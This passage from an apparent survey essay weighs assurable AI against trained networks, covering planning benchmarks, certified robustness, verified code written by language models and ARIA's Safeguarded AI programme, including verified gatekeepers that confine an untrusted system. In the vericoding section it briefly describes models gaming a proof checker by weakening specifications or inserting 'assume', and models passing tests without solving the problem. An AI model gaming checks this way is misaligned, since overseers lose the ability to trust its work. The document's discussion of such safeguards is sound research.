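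Replacing the chess engine's old evaluation with a network made it less readable. An expert could look at the old evaluation and see which concepts had raised or lowered a score, though it had never guaranteed good play. The hand-written search and the rules of chess stayed in the program, so an illegal move is no more likely than before. The engine is now a hybrid, like the Go programs in Russell's testimony, and it uses the network only for evaluation, which never had a specification.

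### Weather

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both kinds of system every day. Its older model, the Integrated Forecasting System, uses physical equations to calculate how the atmosphere will develop. Its newer one, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, is a trained network that began issuing single forecasts in February 2025. On 1 July 2025, ECMWF added an ensemble of 51 slightly different forecasts to the newer system to show users the range of possible weather (ECMWF, 2025).

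Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, found the network better than the physics model on most measures, both near the ground and higher up. Its errors in the medium range, up to 15 days ahead, were typically 5 to 15% smaller. For rain and snow the improvement was about 10%, giving users a forecast of the same quality half a day to a day sooner. For comparison, the centre's November 2024 upgrade to its physics model improved medium-range scores outside the tropics by several percent, and for forecasts of the upper air it was the biggest gain from a single upgrade since 2011. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, report that the network also produces forecasts ten times as fast.

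Tropical cyclones are the exception, because the network tends to underestimate their strength, although it predicts their position much better than the physics model does. Someone deciding whether to evacuate a coast needs to know both position and strength, and a lower average error doesn't make up for underestimating the worst storm of the year. The network otherwise handles extremes well, with fewer large temperature errors than the physics model, especially in still winter weather.

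The physics model also has a much finer grid, with 9 km spacing against the network's 31 km, and ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the physics model "indispensable" for high-resolution forecasts. The network also depends on the physics system, because the second version of the ensemble starts each forecast from that system's estimate of the current weather, according to ECMWF's technical notes. ECMWF says in its *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) that it wants to combine the two and does not aim to replace physical modelling.

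A physics-based forecast has no safety guarantee either, because nobody can prove in advance that it will be correct. But a meteorologist can trace an error to a particular process, such as the way the model represents clouds. A weather service that had to give up the network would lose roughly a tenth of its accuracy and still have a working product. The loss matters, but it is far smaller than one would expect from the puzzle scores.

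### Planning

Planning is finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. In the standard form, someone first writes a file listing the possible actions and their effects. In a delivery problem, for example, a truck might be allowed to drive only between connected cities and to unload only packages it is carrying. A classical planner then searches for a sequence that works. For years, researchers found that language models could not plan reliably even in simple cases.

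Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, compared language models with classical planners on 360 newly generated problems in eight domains. Some problems were very large, with up to 477 blocks to stack and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The classical planners had half an hour and 8 gigabytes of memory for each problem. The language models could not use any tools, so they had to write out the whole plan.

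LAMA, the planner that earlier studies had used as a benchmark, solved 204 problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205. The strongest planner, Scorpion Maidu, which had won one track of a 2023 international competition, solved 234 (65%). Google's newer Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 (68%). Of OpenAI's earlier models, GPT-3.5 had solved none of the problems and GPT-4.1 had solved 20.

The small overall difference hides large differences between domains, each of which had 45 problems.

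| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 21 | 25 |
| Miconic (moving lift passengers) | 45 | 36 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 16 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 |

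The language models did best where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions. Running both systems and keeping whichever plan worked would solve at least 279 of the 360 problems (the sum of the higher figure in each row), far more than either system solved alone.

The models may have seen similar problems in training, so the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which makes no difference to a classical planner. The number of problems GPT-5 solved fell from 205 to 152, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved about 230. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the domains, including Sokoban, from their structure. In the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems in total after the renaming, so memory can't explain most of its score.

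The language models solve nearly as many problems as classical planners but need far more computing power. A planner runs on one processor core and typically finishes within seconds, whereas the language models need large clusters of specialised chips. Classical planners also keep what Corrêa and colleagues call a "decisive advantage" at finding the shortest plan rather than just any plan that works. There is no guarantee that a language model's plan is valid, or that the model will find a plan where one exists.

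The experiment addressed the first of those weaknesses by running every plan through a validation program and discarding the failures. Every plan in the totals is therefore valid relative to the problem file, whichever system wrote it. This is the gatekeeper from the lift example at a larger scale, and here it removed no useful plans, because an invalid plan was worthless. The check was possible only because someone had already written a complete formal description of each problem.

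### Tables of records and seismic signals

Many consequential decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, use a short table of facts about a person, like age, income and past payments. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that such decisions don't need black boxes. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes models that people can understand from black boxes that come with a separate explanation. Suppose a lender's network refuses an applicant and a second program gives income as the main reason. The second program only approximates the network, so it may be wrong about this applicant. If the lender instead adds up points for five facts and refuses anyone below 20, the calculation itself explains the refusal. Rudin proposes replacing black boxes with understandable models in criminal justice, healthcare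 and computer vision.

The case for interpretable models depends on their losing little or no accuracy. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that it is unclear whether a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box, and that one should always try to build an interpretable model that is just as accurate. Most people who use machine learning never try, so the supposed trade-off often goes untested. The claim is most plausible for tabular data, where people have already recorded meaningful features such as missed payments, whereas a model given a photograph has to extract features from the pixels.

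This argument is mainly about who should have to justify a choice, and it doesn't establish that the gap is zero on every tabular dataset. The gap is easy to measure, however. A bank can fit both kinds of model to its own past loans and compare their errors on loans not used to fit either one. If the simple model is half a percentage point less accurate, the bank knows how much accuracy it would give up for a model it can read. A readable model can still be unfair or mistaken, so readability doesn't guarantee safety, but it gives an outsider a much better chance of noticing the fault.

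Russell's own best example is NET-VISA, a system for detecting nuclear tests that he developed with Nimar Arora and Erik Sudderth. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty relies on a worldwide network of stations that record ground vibrations, and software has to decide which recordings belong to the same event and which are noise. NET-VISA uses an explicit probabilistic model of how often events occur in each place, how likely each station is to detect them, and how often stations raise false alarms. It searches for the set of events that best explains all the recordings.

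A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how such a model works. Suppose each of three stations has a 90% chance of detecting an explosion at some location and a 1% chance of a false alarm in the same minute. If two stations report a signal and the third does not, an explosion would produce that pattern with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. Noise alone would produce it with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.0001. The pattern is therefore about 800 times more likely with an explosion than with noise alone. But if the odds of an explosion there in any given minute were only 1 to 10,000 beforehand, the final probability is about 8%. A signal at the third station would raise it to nearly 99%. An inspector who doubts the result can check the source of each number and correct any that are wrong.

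NET-VISA missed 60% fewer events than the software it was meant to replace and located events more accurately, according to *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017). By 2017, the UN had proposed NET-VISA as the treaty's new production system. The same paper extends the approach from lists of detections to the raw signals.

The result shows that an analyzable method can win in an application where mistakes matter. The losing system was an older program that grouped detections by hand-written rules of thumb, so the result doesn't show that analyzable methods beat trained networks. Nor does the 60% figure show whether a present-day network trained on the same recordings would do better or worse.

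### Unequal investment

The performance gap between analyzable methods and trained networks is small where people have already described the problem formally, as in a planning file or a table of loans. It is largest where the system has to discover the rules itself or follow written instructions. This may mean that trained networks have a lasting advantage at the work general-purpose AI has to do. Supporters of assurable designs can reply that the comparison is unfair because almost all the funding has gone to trained networks.

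Chollet and colleagues note in their paper on ARC-AGI-2 that developers scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000 between 2020 and early 2024. The 2020 contest that produced the leading hand-built solver offered $20,000 in prizes. Together, its entries solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, more than the winner solved alone, mostly by variations on brute-force search. No single brute-force entry had reached that figure by the end of 2024. A modest budget for combining the best ideas of 2020 might have advanced the field by years.

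More computing alone would not have helped blind search much. With a library of 100 operations, each added step multiplies the number of possible programs by 100, so 10,000 times as much computing extends the search by only two steps. To do better, researchers need ideas for guiding the search, and trained networks have been the best guides so far. Growing language models 10,000-fold hardly improved their puzzle scores either. Scores jumped in 2024 with methods that adapt to each puzzle during the test.

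Chess and weather forecasting are harder for the investment reply to explain, because the analyzable methods had a head start. Experts had refined Stockfish's evaluation over many test games, yet a small network running on the same ordinary processors immediately outperformed it. ECMWF had existed for 50 years when, in 2025, its first operational network outperformed its physics model on most measures. Unequal effort can't explain why the networks moved ahead in the first place, though it probably explains some of what happened afterwards. The gap between Stockfish's network and its old evaluation tripled in the three years after the network arrived, when there was little reason to keep improving the old evaluation.

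These cases also give a rough estimate of how much of the gap investment doesn't explain. After decades of serious work, analyzable methods were about 10% behind in weather and roughly level in planning, far closer than the 80 or 90 points separating them from trained networks on the puzzle tests. Equal funding might not shrink every gap that far, since weather and planning are also domains that people know how to write down. Nobody has tested how much of the difference is due to funding and how much to the domain, which would mean spending billions of dollars on analyzable methods for language and open-ended work. A legislature that accepts Russell's rule would in effect be ordering that experiment, whereas a company choosing a product this year has to decide based on the current gap.

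## The price of adding a guarantee to a trained network

A developer can also keep a trained network and try to prove something about it, or train a network so that people can understand more of how it works. Researchers have measured the drawbacks of both. Most of the proofs concern image classifiers, because a change too slight for a person to notice can make an ordinary network classify a picture differently.

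### Certified accuracy

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no perturbation below a set size changes the answer. Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 test photographs correctly. Attack software finds a perturbation below that size that flips the answer for 15 of them, and a verifier proves that none exists for 60. For the other 15, it is unknown whether one exists. Ordinary accuracy is 90%, accuracy under attack is 75% and certified accuracy is 60%. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports all three figures for each network. Accuracy under attack can't be lower than certified accuracy, since no attack succeeds where a correct proof exists.

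One way to get such a proof is to pass intervals through the network layer by layer. For example, suppose a picture has two pixels, of brightness *x*₁ = 60 and *x*₂ = 40, and the network has two neurons. One neuron computes *a* = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and the other *b* = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 45). The network outputs "stop sign" if the score *b* − *a* is above zero. Here *a* is 20 and *b* is 55, so the score is 35.

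The verifier covers every small change at once by replacing each brightness with a range and computing the range of each neuron. The lowest possible score is the lowest *b* minus the highest *a*.

| Allowed change | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *a* | *b* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 55 to 65 | 35 to 45 | 10 to 30 | 45 to 65 | 15 to 55 |
| Up to 10 | 50 to 70 | 30 to 50 | 0 to 40 | 35 to 75 | −5 to 75 |
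| Up to 10, darker half of *x*₁ | 50 to 60 | 30 to 50 | 0 to 30 | 35 to 65 | 5 to 65 |
| Up to 10, brighter half of *x*₁ | 60 to 70 | 30 to 50 | 10 to 40 | 45 to 75 | 5 to 65 |

For changes of up to 5, the computed range of the score stays above zero, which completes the proof. For changes of up to 10, the range extends down to −5 and the proof fails, even though the answer never changes. The score for these inputs is 2*x*₂ − 45, which is at least 15. The computed minimum is too low because the method combined the highest *a*, which needs *x*₁ to be 70, with the lowest *b*, which needs *x*₁ to be 50. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, calls such errors "stupid mistakes" but adds that the approach works well in practice.

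Splitting the range of *x*₁ in two makes the proof work, as the last two rows show. But an image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has 3,072 colour values, and halving the range of each once would give 2³⁰⁷² cases. The best verifiers therefore track how neurons depend on one another, which gives tighter bounds than plain intervals, and split only where the bounds are still too loose.

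### How much accuracy a proof costs

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives recent figures for networks trained specifically to be easy to certify. A verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each picture. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a perturbation size of 2/255 means that every value in the picture may change by up to 2.

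*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids the search altogether by building the network so that its output can never change by more than its input does. In a two-class problem where a score above zero means "yes", a score of 0.3 then guarantees that no input change smaller than 0.3 can flip the answer. Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual input values, so the results can't be compared directly with the competition's.

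| Pictures | Allowed change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 in every value | 83.5% | 66.0% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in every value | 57.2% | 35.5% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Length 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Length 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Length 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

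ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and the allowed changes are very small. A change of length 36/255, spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a typical ImageNet input, moves each value by less than a tenth of a 1/255 step.

The difference between the two accuracy columns understates the accuracy lost, because training for certification has already lowered ordinary accuracy. Networks trained without certification in mind reach roughly 99% on CIFAR-10 and 90% on ImageNet, though often with more training data. If a developer wanted a proof with every ImageNet answer, accuracy would fall from about 90% to 41%, and the proof would cover only changes too small to see.

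Some of the loss comes from the verifier. Ladner and colleagues also list a wider network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with higher ordinary accuracy (85.4%) but lower certified accuracy (60.3%). The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the pictures for this network, against 6.6% for the narrower one. If every unfinished case were safe, the wider network would have the higher certified accuracy, 74.6% against 72.6%. A faster verifier could therefore raise certified accuracy without changing the networks.

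Developers can also use randomized smoothing, in which they add random noise to the input many times and average the network's answers. The resulting guarantee is weaker because it holds only with high probability. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026), which uses smoothing noise, reports ordinary accuracy of up to 72.3% on ImageNet and certified accuracy of 32.7% at length 1.5. Both are well above the 41.0% and 22.4% that Hu and colleagues reached at the shorter length of 1, so accepting a less certain guarantee recovers a good deal of accuracy.

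### The size of network that verifiers can handle

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It came with only 18 problems, some of which allowed a single pixel to change. Its inclusion also doesn't mean that any tool proved much about it.

Parameter counts are only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. Another set of test networks had up to 67 million parameters, but most were zero and each network took only two inputs. The transformers, which have the same basic architecture as today's language models, were far smaller. Ladner and colleagues list two for image classification, with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, whose designers had removed layers to make them verifiable. The sentence classifier had about 4,000 parameters.

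OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models. An outside estimate of about 1.8 trillion parameters circulates for GPT-4, a 2023 model, but OpenAI has never confirmed it. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI does publish sizes, and in 2025 it reported about one trillion parameters for its Kimi K2 model. If we guess that a current frontier model has one trillion parameters, it would be about 7,000 times the size of VGGNet16 and 13 million times the size of the larger transformer.

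Networks with a built-in bound can be much bigger. Hu and colleagues trained one with two billion parameters, which reduces the gap to a factor of about 500. They had to leave out attention, the operation that lets a transformer relate each word to the others, because they found no straightforward way to limit how much it amplifies a change. Their method therefore doesn't directly apply to the models that lawmakers worry about most.

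Verifiers also make mistakes, so a safety guarantee from one is only as reliable as its code. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding an input that violated it. The organisers recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for the winner, 94 for the tool in fourth place and 955 for the tool in last place, whose developer blamed a late bug.

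### Networks that people can read

Assurance can also come from understanding how a network works, and here the measured prices differ enormously.

In one of the more expensive approaches, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which most of the parameters had to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero. Each part of the network connects to only a few others, so researchers can trace how it does a task. For each of 20 simple programming tasks, the team cut the network down to the smallest piece that could still do the task. These pieces were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

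In one task, the model had to decide whether a list of numbers needed one closing bracket or two. The researchers found that the model averaged a signal for open brackets over the whole text, and they correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause an error. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero parameters can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary networks.

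But these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of comparable ability, both to train and to run. By Leike's measure, that is a performance tax of at least 9,900%. Gao and colleagues expect better software to reduce it, and they found that larger sparse models have a better trade-off between ability and readability. But they think such networks are "unlikely to ever approach the efficiency of dense networks", and they had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They see the models mainly as a way to study ordinary ones.

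*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a design with a much smaller penalty: Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs. Just before the model produces its next words, its internal signals pass through a layer of named concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000. The contributions add up exactly to the model's score for each word, so a user can see which concepts raised its score and can turn a concept up or down. However, some of the signal passes through unnamed channels.

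The company trained models with and without this layer, in two architectures, over a thousandfold range of compute. The layer imposed a small penalty that stayed constant as the models grew. A regulator would want this kind of like-for-like comparison, but the company ran it on its own product, and the largest commercial models are far outside the tested range. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. That comparison is less controlled because the models also differ in their data and training methods.

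This design requires little sacrifice but provides less assurance. The concept layer makes up 4% of the parameters, and most of the rest belong to a transformer that selects which concepts to activate. A user can learn that the concept "medical dosage" contributed to an answer without learning why the transformer activated it. Sparse models expose more of that computation, but so far only in small models doing simple tasks. Neither design provides a safety guarantee.

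### From pixels to general safety

Even perfect certified accuracy would fall far short of what Russell or Dalrymple and colleagues want. The proof shows only that a network's answer stays the same under small changes to the picture, and that answer may be wrong. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, which researchers can identify because the test pictures are already labelled. Pictures in use have no such labels, so a verifier could certify an answer that mistakes a lorry for a bridge.

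The specification is also unusually easy to write because "no colour value moves by more than two steps" is a statement about numbers. Language is harder to specify. The competition includes sentence classifiers that must recognise, for example, when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. The designers generated paraphrases of each sentence, used a separate language model to turn them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around those lists. The verifier then had to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The proof does not cover paraphrases outside the box, and the language model that produces the numbers remains unverified.

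These proofs also don't involve a world model. A proof about a picture doesn't cover what happens after a car acts on the label. A few of the competition's problems do cover consequences. In one set, the task is to determine whether a controller that starts in a safe state will stay in safe states, for every state within given limits, and the problems include the equations of the machine being controlled. This is much closer to the lift proof, but the networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and at most six numbers describe the state.

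### Why some researchers expect the price to fall

Hu and colleagues argue that certified networks can benefit from scale just as ordinary ones do. On a 400-class version of ImageNet, with image changes up to length 1, making the network four times as wide raised ordinary accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. But the share of correct answers that came with a proof rose only from 57% to 58%. On CIFAR-10, a larger network without extra data had lower certified accuracy at the larger perturbation sizes, so the researchers added computer-generated images. As with analyzable methods, unequal investment may explain part of the remaining gap.

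The paper on sentence classifiers suggests leaving the large network unverified and putting a small verified model in front of it to screen its inputs. This is feasible now, and it fits Omohundro's point that a gatekeeper needs no proof about the parameters of the model behind it. How much protection it gives depends on how well the box of paraphrases matches what people type.

Verification tools are also becoming easier to write. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It scored 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. A clean record on one set of problems doesn't prove that a tool is free of bugs. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof of each property it reports as verified.

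## Trained models that write software and proofs a checker can verify

In Omohundro's approach, an unverified network produces work along with a proof, and a small program checks the proof. This avoids the cost of certifying the network. It is the strongest reply to the competitiveness objection because it uses the most capable model available and gets cheaper as models improve. It suits software especially well, since a program is a precise mathematical object and people can prove many things about it without first modelling physical systems such as power lines or weather.

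### A sorting routine and its proof

Suppose someone wants a routine that sorts a list of numbers. The specification has two clauses. The output must be in ascending order, and it must contain exactly the numbers in the input, each as many times as it appears there. A language model proposes this program:

```
result = an empty list
for each number x in the input:
    insert x into result just before the first larger number,
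    or at the end if there is none
```

The model also supplies a proof, which relies on the fact that after *k* steps, the result is in ascending order and contains exactly the first *k* numbers of the input. This is true at the start, when *k* is 0 and the result is empty. If it is true after *k* steps, the next step inserts the next number of the input with nothing larger to its left and nothing smaller to its right, so it is true after *k* + 1 steps. After the last step, the result contains the whole input in order, as the specification requires.

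The lift proof worked the same way, and the checker only has to confirm each step. If the model had written a version that skips any number already in the list, the input 3, 1, 3 would give 1, 3. The proof would fail at the third step, because the result would be missing one of the first three numbers. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) built a loop that handles such failures in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier reports which step failed, sometimes with a counterexample, and the model tries again until a version passes or it runs out of attempts.

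A model can also cheat by weakening the specification or by assuming the conclusion with Dafny's "assume" command, which makes the verifier accept a statement without proof. Breen and colleagues' system rejects any file that does either. A second language model then looks for tricks that the fixed filters miss, so part of the checking still depends on an unverified network.

No filter helps if the specification is incomplete. Without the second clause, the version that skips repeated numbers would pass with a valid proof, and so would a program that always returns an empty list.

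### What a proof cost before AI

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, the part of an operating system that must have full control of the machine. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code and 480,000 lines of proof. Its makers spent two person-years designing and writing it, eleven proving it correct, and another nine improving their proof tools. It took 227 processor cycles to pass a message, compared with 206 for an unverified microkernel. Verification therefore made message passing about 10% slower, but proving the kernel correct took more than five times as much work as building it.

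From 2012 to 2017, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called HACMS to test whether verified software could keep attackers out of real vehicles. At the start, professional hackers spent six weeks with the source code of an ordinary quadcopter and found a way to take it over in flight. Researchers then replaced much of its software and proved, among other things, that it would ignore any message without valid credentials. The new version lacked some navigation features. The hackers again had six weeks and full access to the code, but could not break in.

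The second phase was closer to the problem of containing an untrusted AI system. The researchers put an unverified camera program in its own compartment on seL4 and gave the hackers administrator rights inside it. During a flight, the hackers destroyed the camera program but could not get out of the compartment, and the quadcopter kept flying normally. The researchers set up a Boeing helicopter in a similar way, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling. They later added a verified monitor that kept the helicopter inside a set area even if its camera arrived with malware installed.

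These reports come from people involved in running the programme, and the tests excluded physical attacks and faulty hardware. Within those limits, the reports are good evidence that a small verified component can confine a large unverified one. Fisher and colleagues recommended concentrating verification on the parts of software that everything else depends on, and did not expect anyone to verify all software. They cited a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in these methods.

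A proof can fail in practice. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and its maker had proved it correct. Researchers who tested C compilers with random programs still found bugs in a part of CompCert that the proof did not cover and in the proof's assumptions about the hardware. They found no wrong translations in the verified part in about six years of processor time.

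### How often AI models succeed

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models thousands of formal specifications and had them write a program and a proof for each. The models usually had five attempts per task.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus (for programs in Rust) | 30.9% | 44.3% |
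| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The last column realistically measures what a user could get, because someone with a reliable checker can run all nine models and keep any answer that passes. Dafny's automated solver fills in many of the proof's steps. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that the models did worse in Lean because they had learned it mainly from pure mathematics.

Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. When the researchers inspected a sample of the successes, they found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had specifications that an AI model had translated badly from another language. The proofs in these cases were valid, but they didn't establish what the original problem required.

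Progress has been fastest on the easiest kind of task, where the program already exists and the model only restores missing hints for the verifier. The best score on DafnyBench, which tests this skill, rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025, and Breen and colleagues reached 92.7% in 2026. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that the test covers only local repairs and doesn't require a model to fix a specification or work across a whole code repository.

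Models scored lower on harder tests in 2026. Breen and colleagues translated 250 competition problems into Dafny. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% in a single attempt, while their loop, with up to 20 attempts, solved 56.4%. On the hardest problems, the loop solved 28%. The researchers ran the verified programs for the easy and medium problems on the competition's original tests. Of 127 programs, 38 passed, 83 ran out of time and 6 ran out of memory. None gave a wrong answer. The specifications required correct answers but generally set no limit on time or memory, so the models could use slow methods that were easier to prove correct. Some of the slowness came from converting the programs to Python.

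*Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) tested AI systems on whole repositories instead of single functions. It used 43 Lean projects built from real software, including cryptographic protocols and distributed systems, with 2,705 specifications. A system completed a project only if it wrote all the code and proved every specification, since any unproved specification leaves room for a bug. The best system completed 27 of the 43 projects, and 10 were not completed by any system. The unfinished projects tended to have rules that span several parts of the program. The systems tried to prove these rules one at a time, but they needed to build intermediate results that later proofs could reuse.

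AI systems have also written machine-checked proofs in mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and Bursuc and colleagues report that Seed-Prover and its companion geometry program solved five of the six problems in 2025. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, published by SoTA Letters, Ammann describes a 2026 example that is closer to everyday software. A team at the organisation that develops Lean used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. The proof doesn't show that the program compresses well, because a program that copied the file without compressing it would have the same property.

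### Specifying what people want

In most of these tests, the models received a finished specification. *P³* (2026) compares eight benchmarks for verified programming, and only two of them require the model to write the specification too. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues that validating specifications is now the main bottleneck. He uses the title term to mean turning what a user informally wants into specifications that a computer can check.

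A request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 is ambiguous. One user would expect 1, 2, 3, 4, and another would expect 1, 3, 4, with both copies of the 2 gone. A model could write a program for either reading and prove it correct. Only the user knows which reading is right, so a computer cannot check the specification the way it checks the proof.

Software can still help users find mistakes in a specification. One method takes a correct example and corrupts the answer. Sorting 3, 1, 3 should give 1, 3, 3, so a good specification accepts that answer and rejects 1, 3. A specification that requires only ascending order accepts both, which exposes the missing clause. GPT-4 wrote a specification for finding the elements shared by two lists, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". This kind of test showed that an empty list always satisfied it.

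Lahiri and his colleagues also built TiCoder, which generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which they give different outputs, and asks the user whether a given output is right. In a small study of 15 professional developers working on benchmark problems, answering a few of these questions raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. In a separate test, correctness conditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs from large Java projects.

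Writing a specification is easier when a detailed written standard already exists. A system called 3DGen turned the text of internet standards into formal descriptions of 20 network formats, and a verified tool used those descriptions to generate programs that read the formats. Proof tools can also catch specifications that contradict themselves. Ye and colleagues let their AI systems submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong, and these proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. But this method won't reveal a specification that is too weak, because such a specification is easy to satisfy.

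### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) budgeted £59 million to turn Guaranteed Safe AI into working systems, the largest public attempt described here. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan, which was to show, in at least one narrow field such as balancing an electricity grid, that AI with quantitative guarantees could outperform existing operations. Leading AI models would help experts write the world model and search for proofs, and a gatekeeper would check the results.

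Each of the programme's three tracks addressed a common objection. The first would build tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs, to answer the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. The second, on machine learning, addressed the claim that a provably safe system "wouldn't be economically competitive". Its researchers were to train a controller with proven safety bounds and show in simulation that it outperformed controllers without them. The third aimed to get an organisation to use such a system, to answer the claim that the economy would adopt only mainstream AI. The last two tracks would have tested the capability and adoption premises directly.

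Dalrymple did not think that guaranteed systems had to match unrestricted AI in value. In his simplified game-theoretic model, rivals could either race ahead or agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees. Under his assumptions, such an agreement could be stable if the restrictions had to last less than 15 years and the restricted systems produced more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI.

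ARIA cancelled the machine-learning track in November 2025, shortly before applications for its next phase closed. Dalrymple explained the decision in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The last four or five leading models had exceeded his expectations, and he now expected many of the abilities the programme needed to arrive "by default". He said he would probably not have selected any of the applicants. He also thought AI companies would want to use the programme's tools for training. A model can learn to pass a set of tests without solving the problem, but it is much harder to get past a checker that requires a proof covering every case.

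ARIA moved the £18 million reserved for that track to the tools. It later dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, gives a further reason for this second change. ARIA had originally assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and it considers that disproved.

Ammann then took over as director, and wrote in the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely". The programme now aims to make society more resilient, and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. Some aim to contain AI agents or protect code on millions of Android devices. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and an independent group of hackers attacks what they produce.

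### A lost race or a cheaper source of proofs

A critic can take this history as evidence that assurable AI failed to compete with deep learning. Ordinary trained networks were improving so quickly that ARIA cancelled the track that would have tested whether a system with guarantees could compete. The programme's director also now thinks its broader aim, a general agreement to run powerful AI only behind gatekeepers, is less likely to be achieved.

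Ammann is more hopeful in her letter in SoTA Letters. Finding a proof has always taken much more work than checking one, and AI is getting good at finding them. She says verifying seL4 took 27 person-years, more than Fisher and colleagues' figures add up to. Even on their lower count of eleven person-years for the proof, a tenfold saving would reduce the work added by verification from 550% of the work of building the kernel to about 55%. The tenfold figure is only an illustration, because the benchmarks measure how many tasks the models solve, not how much labour they save.

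Both conclusions are partly right, because they concern different goals. Faster progress in trained networks has made verified software cheaper, so people who want safer power stations or operating systems are better off than in 2024. It has also made it harder to get everyone to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers, so agreement on a binding rule for all powerful AI is less likely, even though the tools for complying with one have improved.

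### What the checker leaves unproved

The network itself remains unverified, and it may help write the specification. If it also answers questions or operates a web browser, the proofs about its programs don't cover those actions. Ammann acknowledges in the new thesis that how much AI can help people still depends on how reliable the models are and how well their behaviour matches what people intend. She also expects that, as AI produces more proofs, people will have to place more of their trust in specifications and assumptions, and so must audit them carefully.

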